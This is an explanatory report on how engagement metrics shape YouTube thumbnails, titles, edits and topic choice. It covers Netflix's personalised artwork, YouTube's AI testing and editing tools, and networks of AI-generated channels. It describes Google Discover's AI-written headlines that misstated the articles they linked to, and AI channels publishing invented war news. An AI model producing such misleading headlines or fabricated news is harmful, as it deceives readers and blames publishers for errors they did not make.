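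The honest thumbnail can win only if the misleading one loses watch time among people the honest one would have attracted. Some of them might scroll past a picture that looks fake, or click and then leave because they feel tricked. If only the extra viewers it attracts are disappointed, the seconds they watch before leaving still add slightly to the misleading thumbnail's watch time.

A watch-time test can therefore penalise a title or thumbnail that disappoints enough people to make them leave, but it doesn't check whether either is true. It counts as a success someone who glances at the picture, watches six minutes about steel plates and still believes that part of the bridge fell. It also counts someone who realises the truth but finds the repair interesting anyway. People who see the thumbnail and never click may also believe the bridge collapsed, but the test can't detect this because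 they contribute no watch time.

The test is also limited to the versions it receives. If all three thumbnails falsely show a collapsed bridge, the test can only identify which of them is watched most.

### Different images for different viewers

An ordinary A/B test ends with one winner for everyone, even if viewers' preferences differ. Suppose 30% of the bridge video's impressions go to people who often watch engineering videos and 70% go to other viewers. The table gives invented figures for two accurate thumbnails, in minutes of watch time per impression.

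| Thumbnail | Engineering viewers | Other viewers | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of the crack | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.140 |
| Queue of diverted traffic | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.145 |
| The better image for each group | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.175 |

The picture of the traffic wins the ordinary test by a small margin. Showing each group the image it prefers raises watch time by 21% compared with showing everyone the traffic picture. A system can learn these preferences with a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that uses information about each viewer to choose a version.

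Netflix was using this method by 2017. In a blog post that December, its engineers explained that the image for *Good Will Hunting* could depend on what a member had watched. Someone who watched many romances might see Matt Damon with Minnie Driver, while someone who preferred comedies might see Robin Williams.

Netflix showed some members randomly chosen images for its titles and recorded who went on to watch. Engineers could then test a new selection rule on these records before using it on members. They kept only the cases where the random image matched the one the new rule would have chosen, and calculated what share of those members played the title. Because the original images were chosen at random, this gave a fair estimate of how the rule would perform. In a later live test, personalised images did better on Netflix's main metrics than showing everyone the single best image, and the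 improvement was larger for titles a member hadn't interacted with before.

To avoid favouring clickbait, the engineers also considered the quality of viewing after each play. Otherwise, the system could learn to choose images that persuade people to start a film they soon abandon. This is similar to YouTube's reasoning about watch time and has the same weakness when people keep watching.

In October 2018, the writer Stacia L. Brown, who is Black, shared the image Netflix had shown her for *Like Father*, a comedy starring Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. It featured two Black actors with small parts. Other Black viewers reported similar images, including one for *Love Actually* that gave prominence to Chiwetel Ejiofor, who has a minor role. They objected that Netflix was misrepresenting films with mostly white casts to get them to watch. Netflix replied that it didn't ask members for their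 race, gender or ethnicity, and that it personalised images using their viewing history.

That reply may be accurate without answering the complaint. If people who watch many films with Black leads are more likely to play a title when its image shows Black actors, a bandit can learn this from viewing history alone. It will then show such images to many Black viewers without any data on race. The picture from *Like Father* was also genuine, since both actors appear in the film, but it misleadingly suggested that they were the stars. A check for fabricated images would not have caught this.

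YouTube announced a similar system, called dynamic thumbnails, in September 2026. IT之家 reported that creators can upload up to three images for a video, and YouTube picks the most suitable one for each audience to try to increase watch time. According to a later YouTube blog post, summarised in *Klick-Roulette* (Schock, 2026), the system first splits viewers randomly between the images, then gradually shows the best-performing image to more of them. The best-performing image can differ between groups. Schock adds that the post gave no figures for how much this increases viewing.

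Dividing the audience leaves less data on each group and could also make misleading thumbnails harder to catch. If engineers left quickly after clicking a picture of a collapsed bridge and other viewers stayed, the system could learn to show the accurate close-up to engineers and the false picture to everyone else. Engineers, who are best able to spot the mistake, would then be less likely to see it. No one has reported this happening on YouTube, but the design makes it possible.

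In a show recorded after the September announcement, several creators worried that YouTube's testing tools could make videos feel the same, according to Rijo (2026) in *Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates*. If most audiences respond to the same expressions and colours, thousands of separate tests could well produce similar thumbnails. Personalisation may weaken that effect by continuing to show an unusual image to the group that likes it, but only if the creator uploads one.

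### Automatic replacement of weak thumbnails

Stout reported in October 2026 that YouTube planned to introduce a new system before the end of the year. It would monitor a thumbnail's performance and swap in a better one if it did badly, without human involvement. A few days later, Rijo wrote that most of the tools YouTube had announced still had no release date.

Part of this plan now appears to be in use. According to Schock, dynamic thumbnails were available by December 7, and they can switch viewers from a weak image to another without the creator approving each change. Stout may have been describing the same tool. But dynamic thumbnails use images that the creator has uploaded, so a person has had the chance to reject each one.

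As of early December 2026, YouTube doesn't appear to have launched a system that makes a new thumbnail for a published video and puts it up without the creator's approval. Its agent for older videos only suggests changes. With dynamic thumbnails, the creator has to supply the picture of the collapsed bridge before the system can favour it. If the system could generate replacements itself, a false image could reach viewers without anyone at the channel having seen it.

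### AI headlines in Google Discover

AI-written headlines have already appeared on news articles without the publishers' approval. In December 2025, Sean Hollister of The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos in Google's phone app, was showing some users very short AI-written headlines in place of the publishers' own. The last example in the table comes from his follow-up report in January 2026.

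| AI headline | What the linked article reported |
|---|---|
| "Steam Machine price revealed" | The games company Valve had not announced a price |
| "BG3 players exploit children" | Players of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* had found a trick that used child characters |
| "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | AMD had outsold Nvidia in graphics cards at one German retailer |
| "US reverses foreign drone ban" | The ban had not been reversed, as the article itself explained |

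The first and last headlines were false. The one about *Baldur's Gate 3* was sensational as well as misleading, since many readers wouldn't recognise "BG3" as a game. The AMD headline turned one shop's sales into a general claim. The AI seems to have lost the detail that made the original *Baldur's Gate 3* and AMD headlines accurate when it cut them to a few words.

Publishers could also take the blame for errors they didn't make. Discover showed the new headlines alongside links to their articles, and Hollister found that a notice about AI-generated content appeared only after a reader tapped "See more". Unlike YouTube creators, who can read a title before using it, these publishers had no chance to check the headlines first.

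Google first described the headlines as a small design experiment for some Discover users, meant to make topic details easier to take in before people followed the links. By January 2026 it was calling them a feature, and told The Verge that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". It also said that the headlines drew on information from several sites and weren't rewrites of any one article's headline. This might explain how a headline came to differ from the article below it, but a reader shown a link to one article would still reasonably expect the two to agree.

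Hollister's examples show that the errors happened, but not how common they were or that optimising for engagement caused them. Google didn't say that it selected the headlines by clicks or reading time, and a system told only to be brief could make the same mistakes. User satisfaction is a better goal than clicks, but it is also a poor measure of accuracy. Someone who reads "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied, because they don't know that the headline is false.

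## Editing the pace and opening of a video

YouTube records when viewers stop watching a video. Creators use this record to decide what to cut, and AI tools now do some of the cutting. YouTube also plans to let creators test different cuts of the same video on viewers.

### How to read a retention curve

Suppose the creator of the Mill Street videos makes a third one, ten minutes long, about the bridge's reopening. Its retention curve will probably fall fastest at the start, when people who clicked by accident or expected something else leave. The title, as well as the edit, can therefore cause a steep opening drop.

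After the opening, most curves slope down gently. A dip, where the curve falls and then recovers, usually means that people skipped a passage, such as a sponsor's message. A spike means that people replayed a moment or jumped straight to it. If the curve falls suddenly and stays down, viewers have left for good, but the curve doesn't show why. If the fall comes just after the presenter gives the reopening date, for example, they may have been bored or they may have learned what they wanted to know.

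To see why the area under this curve equals the average view duration, take four viewers who leave after 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes. They watch 18 minutes in total, an average of 4.5. On the curve, retention is 100% for the first minute, 75% for the second, 50% for the next three and 25% for the last five. Multiplying each share by its number of minutes gives 1 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.25, which is also 4.5. Each minute of the video adds to the average in proportion to the share of people who watch it. If R(t) is the share still watching at time t and L is the length of the video, the average view duration is

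D = ∫₀ᴸ R(t) dt.

Suppose retention for the reopening video falls evenly to 60% at 30 seconds, then evenly to 30% at the end. The first half-minute contributes 0.5 × (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40 minutes, and the rest contributes 9.5 × (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 4.275 minutes, so the average watch time is 4.68 minutes.

If a new opening keeps 75% of viewers at 30 seconds, and the audience then shrinks by the same proportion as before, 37.5% remain at the end. Average watch time rises by about 24% to 5.78 minutes, with 0.44 minutes from the first 30 seconds and 5.34 from the rest. Only about two of the extra 66 seconds come from the opening, and the others come from people who would have left but now stay for later parts of the video.

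That gain depends on the rest of the video keeping the viewers who stayed because of the new opening. If they had all left by the two-minute mark, the average would rise by only 9 seconds.

### When a shorter cut loses

Cutting weak material can raise the share of a video that people watch but reduce the time they spend watching it. Suppose a creator keeps the old opening but removes three dull minutes from the middle, and the share of viewers who reach the end rises from 30% to 40%. Average viewing time can still fall because the video is three minutes shorter.

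| Version | Length | Still watching at 30 seconds | Still watching at the end | Average view duration | Average share viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 60% | 30% | 4.68 minutes | 47% |
| New opening | 10 minutes | 75% | 37.5% | 5.78 minutes | 58% |
| Dull minutes removed | 7 minutes | 60% | 40% | 3.65 minutes | 52% |

Viewers watch a larger share of the seven-minute cut than of the original, but they spend over a minute less on it on average. Even if everyone who passed the 30-second mark stayed to the end, the short version would average only 4.3 minutes per viewer. An editing agent told to maximise watch time would therefore keep the dull minutes, while one told to maximise the share viewed would remove them.

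The shorter cut could still get more total watch time than the original if the recommender showed it to more people, but it would need 28% more views just to match it. Creators can't calculate whether that will happen, because YouTube doesn't publish the weight it gives to each ranking signal. Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in September that the weighting differs from one viewer to another, according to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates*.

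### Edits that hold viewers

Removing pauses is the simplest way to tighten a video. If the presenter leaves a hundred gaps of 0.6 seconds between sentences, cutting them shortens the reopening video from ten minutes to nine. If viewers still leave at the same points in the story, watch time falls by about a tenth. To keep watch time the same, the share of the video viewed has to rise from 47% to 52%. Removing pauses therefore increases watch time only if the pauses were driving people away.

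Editors also change the picture more often, by switching camera angles, zooming in or inserting other footage. They often move a few seconds of the climax to the front too. For the reopening video, that might be the first lorry rolling onto the repaired bridge. Such a preview can help people by showing them what they are about to watch, but it can also mislead them if the creator shows the lorry braking sharply and leaves out the dog on the road that made it brake.

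Delaying an answer can raise watch time even when most viewers give up waiting for it. Suppose 100 people click on a video only to find out when a bridge reopens. If the presenter gives the date after one minute, they all leave with the answer, having watched 100 minutes in total. If the presenter gives it after eight minutes, perhaps 60 people give up after two minutes and 40 wait. Total watch time is then 120 + 320 = 440 minutes, more than four times as much, although most viewers left without the date and the rest spent seven extra minutes getting it.

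Human editors worked this way long before AI tools could. Jimmy Donaldson runs MrBeast, the most-subscribed channel on YouTube. His guide for new employees, *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, leaked in 2024. In it, he tells them to watch click-through rate, average view duration and average percentage viewed. He says the goal is to make the best YouTube videos, which he distinguishes from the funniest or best-looking ones.

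The guide treats the first minute as the most important because videos lose the most viewers then, and it advises staff to show early that the video will deliver what its title promised. In one video, a man could win $500,000 by living inside a circle for 100 days. Donaldson's team brought in his house by crane about 30 seconds into the video instead of having it there from the start. For a video about surviving for weeks in the woods, the guide recommends covering several days in the first three minutes instead of lingering on day one. It then calls for something especially impressive at around the three-minute mark to renew interest.

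Donaldson's success doesn't show how much each of these techniques contributes, since few creators can afford cranes and half-million-dollar prizes. In March 2024, he wrote on X that he had spent the past year slowing his videos down and giving scenes more time, and that his views had risen sharply. He urged other creators to abandon very fast, overstimulating editing. This is one creator's account, and he changed several things at once, but it is a reason to doubt that the fastest editing always keeps the most people watching.

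### Cutting speed, attention and comprehension

Controlled experiments suggest that faster cutting attracts attention but can make a video harder to remember. In *The Effects of Production Pacing and Arousing Content on the Information Processing of Television Messages*, Annie Lang and colleagues (1999) compared calm and exciting television messages at different speeds. Faster pacing and exciting material each increased viewers' arousal and the mental effort they gave to a message. When a message was both fast and exciting, viewers remembered less of its content, probably because they had more to process than they could manage.

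The kind of cut also seems to matter. Lang and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Edits on Arousal, Attention, and Memory for Television Messages*, studied changes of camera within a single scene. More frequent changes raised attention and improved memory. A switch between views of the Mill Street inspector adds little new information, while a jump from the inspector to a diagram to a traffic jam makes the viewer work out a new scene each time.

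Studies of sped-up lectures offer some evidence on whether viewers can follow a video with its pauses removed. Dillon Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Double Time*, found that students understood lecture videos about as well at up to twice the normal speed as at normal speed, but understood less at two and a half times. This suggests that people can follow much faster delivery than most presenters use.

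Well-placed pauses can help viewers understand a video. In *When Learning Is Just a Click Away* (2001), Richard Mayer and Paul Chandler showed students a short narrated animation about how lightning forms. Students who could stop between segments were better at applying the explanation to new problems than those who saw it run straight through. Cutting an empty second after "um" is probably harmless, but cutting the second after a difficult diagram may make it harder to understand.

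*The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function* (Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson, 2011) compared four-year-olds who had spent nine minutes watching a fast, fantastical cartoon, watching a slower educational one, or drawing. The children who watched the fast cartoon did worse on tests of self-control and related skills. This doesn't establish that fast editing damages attention, although people often cite studies of children as evidence that it does. The two cartoons differed in more than speed, and later experiments by Lillard's group pointed to the fantastical events as the likelier cause. The children also took the tests immediately after watching, so the results can't show lasting harm.

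There is little evidence on how editing for retention affects what adults learn from online videos, which is the most important question here. Lang's experiments used television messages from the 1990s. In most laboratory studies, people watch what the researcher gives them, whereas bored viewers on YouTube leave. A slower cut might teach more to everyone who finishes it but still teach fewer people overall. YouTube could easily measure the loss of viewers, but retention data alone wouldn't show whether those who finished had learned more.

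### AI tools that review and recut drafts

In 2025, Google's *Powering the future of entertainment together at Made on YouTube* introduced Edit with AI, which turns raw footage into a first draft of a YouTube Short. The tool picks out highlights, adds transitions, suggests music and can generate a voiceover in English or Hindi, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube turns to AI editing tools to fuel the next wave*.

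In September 2026, YouTube announced an assistant that works earlier and on longer material. It reviews scripts and rough cuts and offers notes meant to tighten the story before the creator finishes the video, according to gen-ai.news' *YouTube adds AI tools to Creator Studio with script coaching, smart thumbnails* (2026). For the reopening video, it might flag that the presenter spends 50 seconds on the bridge's history before mentioning that the bridge has reopened. The creator can then move the news forward, or keep the history because it explains why the crack went unnoticed.

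A second tool makes the changes itself. In Shorts and in YouTube Create, the company's editing app, creators can describe what they want in a chat, and the software trims pauses and reorders clips to improve the pace. Stout wrote in October that nobody yet knew how well it worked. Stout also asked whether YouTube's tools use any non-public information about its recommender. If they do, creators would have a strong reason to accept the advice, and their videos might grow more alike; otherwise, the advice is closer to what any other editing assistant could give.

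Trimming and reordering can change what a person appears to say. Suppose a reporter asks the inspector whether anyone knew about the crack last year, and the inspector hesitates for four seconds before saying no. A tool that removes silences would make the denial sound confident. If it also moved the "no" to follow a question about whether the bridge is safe, the video would falsely show the inspector saying the bridge is unsafe, even though all the footage is real. A creator who checks only that the new cut flows well could miss either change.

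### YouTube's plan to test different cuts

At the same event, YouTube announced that creators will be able to test up to three cuts of a video to find out "which hook performs best". A hook is an opening designed to keep people watching. In an interview reported by Rijo, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, included the tests among the most important updates for creators. The tests will cover both Shorts and long videos, according to OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to creators. Heer expects them to launch in 2027.

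Al Bayan's *3 نسخ لفيديو واحد.. ماذا تخفي عنك خوارزمية يوتيوب؟* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report, explains that YouTube will first show different cuts of a video to small parts of the audience and compare their retention curves. After seven days, the creator can choose the winning cut or let the system decide. All the cuts will share one link.

YouTube says the tool will help creators select the cut that "holds audience attention best". If the cuts differ in length, the result can depend on whether attention is measured by average view duration or by the share of the video viewed, as it did for the ten-minute and seven-minute versions of the reopening video. The same cut scores highest on both metrics if all the cuts are equally long.

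As with title tests, small channels may rarely get a clear winner. The first Mill Street video had 3,500 views. If YouTube had split those evenly among three cuts, each would have had about 1,170. With retention at 30 seconds near 60%, chance would produce a gap of at least four percentage points between two equally good cuts in about one test in twenty. A creator could detect a much better opening with that many views, but not a slightly better one. Testing on a small part of the audience would make differences even harder to detect.

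### The dispute over viewers seeing different versions

Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer known as MKBHD with more than 21 million subscribers, objected in a video essay called *Dear YouTube*. He asked whether viewers would know they were part of a test, and how they could make sense of comments from people who had seen another cut. He also asked what would happen to links to a particular second. If one version of the reopening video has a 40-second introduction and another has none, a comment about "the inspector at 5:10" will send some viewers to the wrong scene.

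Brownlee's broader concern was that YouTube depends on a shared experience. In *Dear Software Makers*, Nielsen (2026) quoted him as saying that "we're all watching the same video", and that showing people different versions breaks this understanding. Brownlee conceded that he might sound like an older creator resisting change, but asked others not to use the feature. He argued that creators learn more by finishing one video and starting the next than by comparing versions of the same one, and that constant optimisation removes what makes a video creative. Nielsen agreed, giving *Moby-Dick* as an example of a book that didn't tell its story in the most efficient way.

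Al Bayan pointed to a more serious problem for news, political interviews and product reviews, where leaving out an introduction or reordering a few sentences can change the impression a video gives. Journalists quote YouTube videos and teachers use them in class, so people treat them as public records. If viewers see different versions, someone could criticise a claim that others never heard.

YouTube has addressed only some of this. Its engineers told Brownlee that they intend the feature for slightly different versions of a video, not for separate videos, and that an AI system will check whether the cuts are similar enough. That would prevent the most extreme cases, but two cuts can share almost all their footage and still differ in meaning. If one includes the inspector saying that the crack "could have" brought the bridge down, and the other trims those two words, a check that measures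 shared footage would pass both.

YouTube's thumbnail tests suggest part of an answer. In 2024, YouTube said each account would see only one thumbnail for a given video, so that nobody would click on the same video twice by mistake. With the same rule for cuts, someone who came back to finish the reopening video would find the version they had started, though two friends discussing it could still have seen different ones. A visible label and a way to open the other cuts would address more of Brownlee's questions, but by early October YouTube hadn't said how it would handle comments, likes or timestamps.

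### The case for tighter editing

Viewers benefit when creators remove material that nobody wants. If 1,050 people watch the reopening video to the end, cutting a minute of empty pauses saves them more than 17 hours in total. A better opening can also help viewers tell sooner whether a video is worth their time. Before these tests, an editor with three possible openings had to choose one by instinct and discard the others.

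Film studios have tested their work on audiences for decades. *YouTube Testing Everything* (Enns, 2026) gives several examples in which this seems to have helped. Test audiences for the comedy *Shaun of the Dead* found its ending abrupt, so the filmmakers added about 15 seconds, which later audiences liked. *The Bourne Supremacy* scored 10 points higher after a $200,000 reshoot of its ending. The pilot of the 1960s *Batman* series scored unusually badly with an audience that rated it by turning dials. Adding a laugh track and then narration made no difference, so the producers knew they needed to try something else.

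Enns admits that the comparison with YouTube is imperfect. Studios usually give test audiences a questionnaire, which measures their satisfaction, and finish testing before the public sees the film. YouTube's test will run on the public and compare how long people watch. Such a test could easily have missed the problem with the abrupt ending of *Shaun of the Dead*, because anyone disappointed by the ending would already have watched the whole film.

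## Choosing topics and producing videos at volume

Creators have long chosen video topics by studying what worked before, and software now does much of this analysis. On some channels, software also writes, voices and illustrates the videos, so each new one costs very little to make.

### How software finds a subject

Most idea tools start from "outliers", videos that did much better than usual for their channel. An agent collects view counts from the creator's channel and similar channels, picks out the outliers, looks for a common theme and proposes variations on it. Suppose an engineering channel that averages 3,500 views publishes "The dam that nearly failed" and gets 56,000, or 16 times its average. If the agent finds similar hits about a tunnel and a stadium roof, it may identify the theme as near-disasters and suggest "The crane that almost fell on a school" to the creator of the Mill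 Street videos.

Companies calculate the multiplier in different ways. Spotter Studio's *Outliers Overview* describes comparing a video's views in its first seven days with the channel's average over six months, so that old videos don't benefit from years of extra viewing. TubeLab's *How to generate engaging Youtube video ideas?* gives a simpler rule, which divides a video's views by the channel's average and treats any result above 1 as an outlier. That would include a large share of all videos. TubeLab's own software uses a z-score instead:

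z = (v − μ)/σ,

where v is the video's views, μ the channel's average and σ the standard deviation of its views. On a channel that averages 3,500 views, a video with 9,500 has a multiplier of 2.7. If the standard deviation is 2,000, its z-score is 3, which is unusual. If it is 6,000, the z-score is only 1, and the channel has results like this fairly often.

TubeLab recommends that a creator who wants ideas about baseball collect outliers about other sports, then press a button that uses ChatGPT to generate ten ideas inspired by them. It also suggests searching for phrases like "baseball controversies", which would fill the collection with videos about conflict before ChatGPT generated any ideas. The multiplier doesn't depend on accuracy, so if "They KNEW it would collapse" were the biggest outlier about bridges, an agent could copy its accusation along with its subject.

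### What YouTube's tools use and what they leave to the creator

YouTube has offered creators two main AI tools for ideas. The first, the Inspiration tab, opens with nine suggestions based on the channel's data. YouTube says each suggestion comes with indicators of audience interest, a summary of insights from comments, and "prediction signals" about how well it might do. The tab also lists related videos on topics the channel's audience watched in the past 28 days. If the creator picks an idea, the AI can draft an outline, a title, a thumbnail and a hook.

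Measures of past interest put unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage. In the Trends tab, YouTube rates an audience's interest in a topic from "very low" to "very high", using videos with more than 1,000 views a week. A subject that few people have covered may score badly because there has been little to watch. YouTube partly allows for this by describing low interest as a chance to introduce a new topic and telling creators to trust their instincts. The tab also lists "content gaps", searches for which viewers can't find enough good results, which could lead creators away from what others are making.

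YouTube began phasing out the Inspiration tab in August 2026 and now directs creators to Ask Studio, according to OutlierKit's *YouTube Built Its Own Outlier Finder Into Studio* (2026). Hutchinson's *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* (2026) reports that YouTube extended this chat assistant to all users of its mobile app for creators in November. Ask Studio combines the channel's own analytics and comments with public information from YouTube, and YouTube says the assistant never uses other channels' private data. This suggests that Ask Studio's advice doesn't rely on inside knowledge of the recommender, although Stout had raised that possibility.

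The prompts YouTube recommends are mostly about past success. Its *You bring the magic, we bring the tools* suggests asking for five ideas based on the channel's most successful topics of the last six months. *Ask Studio*, its guide for beginners, suggests asking for three ideas based on the comments under one video. For the Mill Street channel, the first prompt would probably produce more ideas about bridges. The second would give extra weight to the few viewers who comment.

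The creator still chooses the idea, researches it and makes the video. YouTube warns that the Inspiration tab's ideas may be inaccurate, which matters most when an idea contains a factual claim. If the AI proposed "Five more bridges with the Mill Street crack", the creator would have to check whether any such bridges exist.

In September 2026, YouTube announced a third tool, called Research, which lists other channels' videos with an outlier multiplier beside each. Screenshots from an earlier trial showed multipliers from 4 to 132. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube Tests Redesigned Studio Analytics With AI Insight Cards*, Mario Joos, a strategist who has worked with MrBeast, thought the multiplier compared a video's first seven days with the rest of its channel's output, but he wasn't sure. A filter limits the list to videos that the creator's own viewers watch. As OutlierKit concedes,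 only YouTube can offer this filter, because only YouTube has those viewers' private histories. By early October, YouTube had given no launch date for Research.

### Luck among the outliers

TubeLab sells a search tool for finding outliers, which are videos that beat their channel's average, and calls them "validated ideas". vidIQ's *Find Outliers and Viral Videos in Your Niche* advertises a similar tool. An outlier may have done well because the idea was good, or because the recommender happened to show it to the right people on a quiet news day. Copying the idea doesn't reproduce that luck, so the copy may not do as well.

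Suppose appeal and luck each multiply a video's views, and on a logarithmic scale they vary equally and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. A video with 16 times the usual views then typically owes a factor of 4 to each. Another video with the same appeal would have new luck, so its typical result would be 4 times the usual views. More generally, if a share ρ of the variation comes from appeal, a video with multiplier M has a typical repeat of

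M^ρ.

If appeal accounts for only a quarter of the variation in views, a repeat of a video that got 16 times the usual views will typically get only twice the usual views, even if the copy is as appealing as the original.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, 2006) suggests that luck can matter a great deal to what becomes popular. More than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. In eight separate groups, participants could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but different songs became hits in different groups. Studying one group's hits would have revealed little about why a song of middling quality had done well there. YouTube differs from the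 experiment's music website, but its recommender also uses early responses to decide what to show next.

Searching more videos makes the problem worse because it turns up more that did well by chance. Spotter Studio searches over 50 million. If all of them were equally appealing, but one in a thousand got 10 times its channel's usual views by chance, the search would still find over 50,000 outliers.

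To find out whether a theme works, an agent would have to count the videos that flopped as well as the hits. OutlierKit presents a ranking video called "How to DESTROY Your 20s" as a format worth copying because it got 565,000 views, 84.8 times the usual number, on a channel with 34,600 subscribers. But OutlierKit looked only at the biggest hit from each of the seven channels it compared, so it didn't check how many similar ranking videos had flopped. Suppose 400 videos use the "nearly failed" theme and four of them get 10 times their channels' usual views. If 1% of all videos do that well, the theme made no difference.

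Outliers are still a better guide than nothing. Several hits on unrelated channels are less likely to be luck than a single hit, though they may all have followed the same news event.

Copying them also pushes channels towards the same subjects. YouTube's *Tips to learn what viewers are watching* already advises creators to look for a theme in the titles and thumbnails of videos that their audience watches elsewhere. OutlierKit, which sells a competing product, argues that two channels with similar viewers will get nearly identical lists from the Research tool. The point still seems right, and it applies to any tool that gives similar channels the same data.

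Suppose twenty engineering channels see the dam video on their lists and each makes its own video about a near-disaster. If 50,000 people each want to watch two more such videos, the new ones average 5,000 views, far fewer than the 56,000 that led the channels to copy the original.

### From judging one idea to publishing many

On an automated channel, a language model writes the script, a synthetic voice reads it, an image or video generator illustrates it, and software assembles the parts and uploads the finished video. The only human work may be choosing the subject, or setting up the system and checking which videos spread.

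Creators can make videos cheaply without automating every step. A student named Garilao said his AI videos took one or two hours each (MPR News, 2025). He thought up the stories himself, then used ChatGPT to create the characters and KlingAI to animate them. In his best month he made $9,000, more than he expected to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating.

When videos cost little to make, publishing many of them can be profitable even if few become hits. If only hits earn money, publishing is profitable on average when the chance of a hit multiplied by what a hit earns is greater than the cost of making a video. Suppose an automated video costs $2 and one in 100 earns $500. A hundred of them cost $200 and earn $500 on average. With the same odds and earnings, a creator who spent $300 on each video would lose an average of $29,500 per hundred videos, so that creator has to judge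 ideas carefully before producing them.

If each video has a probability p of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit among n videos is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 videos and 95% after 300. The publisher can post ten videos on each of ten subjects, see which subject spreads, and make the next hundred about that. This method is close to a bandit algorithm, with the recommender supplying the test audience for free. The publisher also has less need than an ordinary creator to know whether a video succeeded through luck or appeal, because a lucky video still earns money and the failures cost almost nothing.

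Platforms can strengthen or weaken this incentive. In October 2026, YouTube was testing a monthly bonus for selected Shorts creators who upload consistently, with extra money for views, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). But three months earlier, YouTube had tightened its payment rules against mass-produced videos.

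### Counting AI channels

The most widely quoted count comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing's staff looked through the top 100 trending channels in every country and picked out those they considered AI slop. They took views, subscribers and estimated income from Social Blade, a website that tracks channels. According to the Hungarian news report *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026), 278 of 15,000 channels published only AI-generated videos, and together they had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million a year in income.

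Kapwing is a video-editing company, so it gains publicity from a striking result. It described its method, but other people might classify some channels differently. The 278 channels are 1.9% of the sample, which doesn't represent YouTube as a whole because it contains only trending channels and includes as many from a small country as from a large one. The income figures are less reliable than the counts because Social Blade estimates income from views, and Kapwing didn't know whether the channels were earning anything.

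Kapwing also opened a new account and scrolled through 500 Shorts. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported this in its headline as 20% of YouTube videos being AI slop, but the figure describes one account's feed. None of the first 16 Shorts was AI slop or "brainrot", Kapwing's term for nonsensical, compulsive videos. If the tester lingered on AI videos to classify them, the recommender may have responded by showing more.

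A separate Guardian analysis cited by Kapwing found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content. This share can be higher than among a country's leading channels because new channels that publish a lot can grow quickly without yet ranking among the leaders.

These figures are good evidence that AI channels are numerous and reach large audiences, but weaker evidence that viewers want them. YouTube counts a Shorts view from the first frame, so the totals include people who swiped away immediately. Kapwing says only Google knows whether AI videos appeared in its test feed because the recommender boosted them or because so many are uploaded. Google could check by comparing AI videos' share of uploads with their share of impressions.

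Some viewers clearly like these AI videos. A South Korean channel called Three Minutes Wisdom, which typically shows cute pets defeating wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, an average of over 14 million each. That average is hard to explain by volume alone. Subscriptions are better evidence than views that people like a channel, because they have to choose to subscribe. But neither measure shows what people would have picked from a feed with fewer AI videos.

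### Invented news and celebrity stories

On January 2, 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. The channel belonged to a network of 26 described in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation.

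The channels published in Russian and English, mostly with synthetic voices, and five used AI-generated newsreaders. At least one channel left a language model's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions, so probably nobody had read the descriptions before publication. The videos mixed real news with invented events, such as strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, and presented both in the same way.

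Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched to Ukraine at about the same time, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with the channels testing which subjects drew the most engagement. The news was also changing, but channels that had rarely mentioned Ukraine dropped their old subject almost entirely.

The network had nearly 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them from one channel. The view total probably overstates the audience for the AI videos, because some of the accounts were years old and DFRLab suspects they were repurposed in 2025. DFRLab saw advertisements on the channels' videos but couldn't tell whether the channels received advertising money. Of the 26 channels, 23 were still active on March 23, 2026, and similar channels had appeared during the investigation.

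Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found a different group of 26 channels using false claims and AI-generated material about the trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. About 900 videos on these channels had drawn nearly 70 million views in 12 months, an average of about 78,000 each.

One of these channels, Pak Gov Update, started with amateurish videos about pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which got 18,000 views. It then switched to videos about Combs, and one of nearly 30 minutes, "Jay-Z Breaks His Silence on Diddy Controversy", got 113,000 views. The thumbnail showed the rapper Jay-Z crying above the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he never said, and the video contained nothing new from him.

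Neither investigation measured what viewers believed. DFRLab plausibly argues that false reports are more persuasive when they are mixed with accurate ones. Kapwing points to research on the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly. A network that posts near-identical videos on several channels supplies that repetition. To find out how many people the Mykolaiv video misled, researchers could show it to a random half of a group and later ask everyone whether the port was still standing.

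Like the picture of the collapsed bridge, a false thumbnail can mislead people who never click on it. If 5% of impressions led to a view, the Jay-Z thumbnail would have been shown about 2.3 million times to get the video's 113,000 views.

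## What engagement selects for: evidence from real audiences

To find out what engagement favours, researchers compare several headlines for the same story, or a ranked feed with an unranked one, because popular content alone doesn't show it. People wrote most of the headlines and posts in these comparisons, so the results show what audiences rewarded before AI tools began writing for them.

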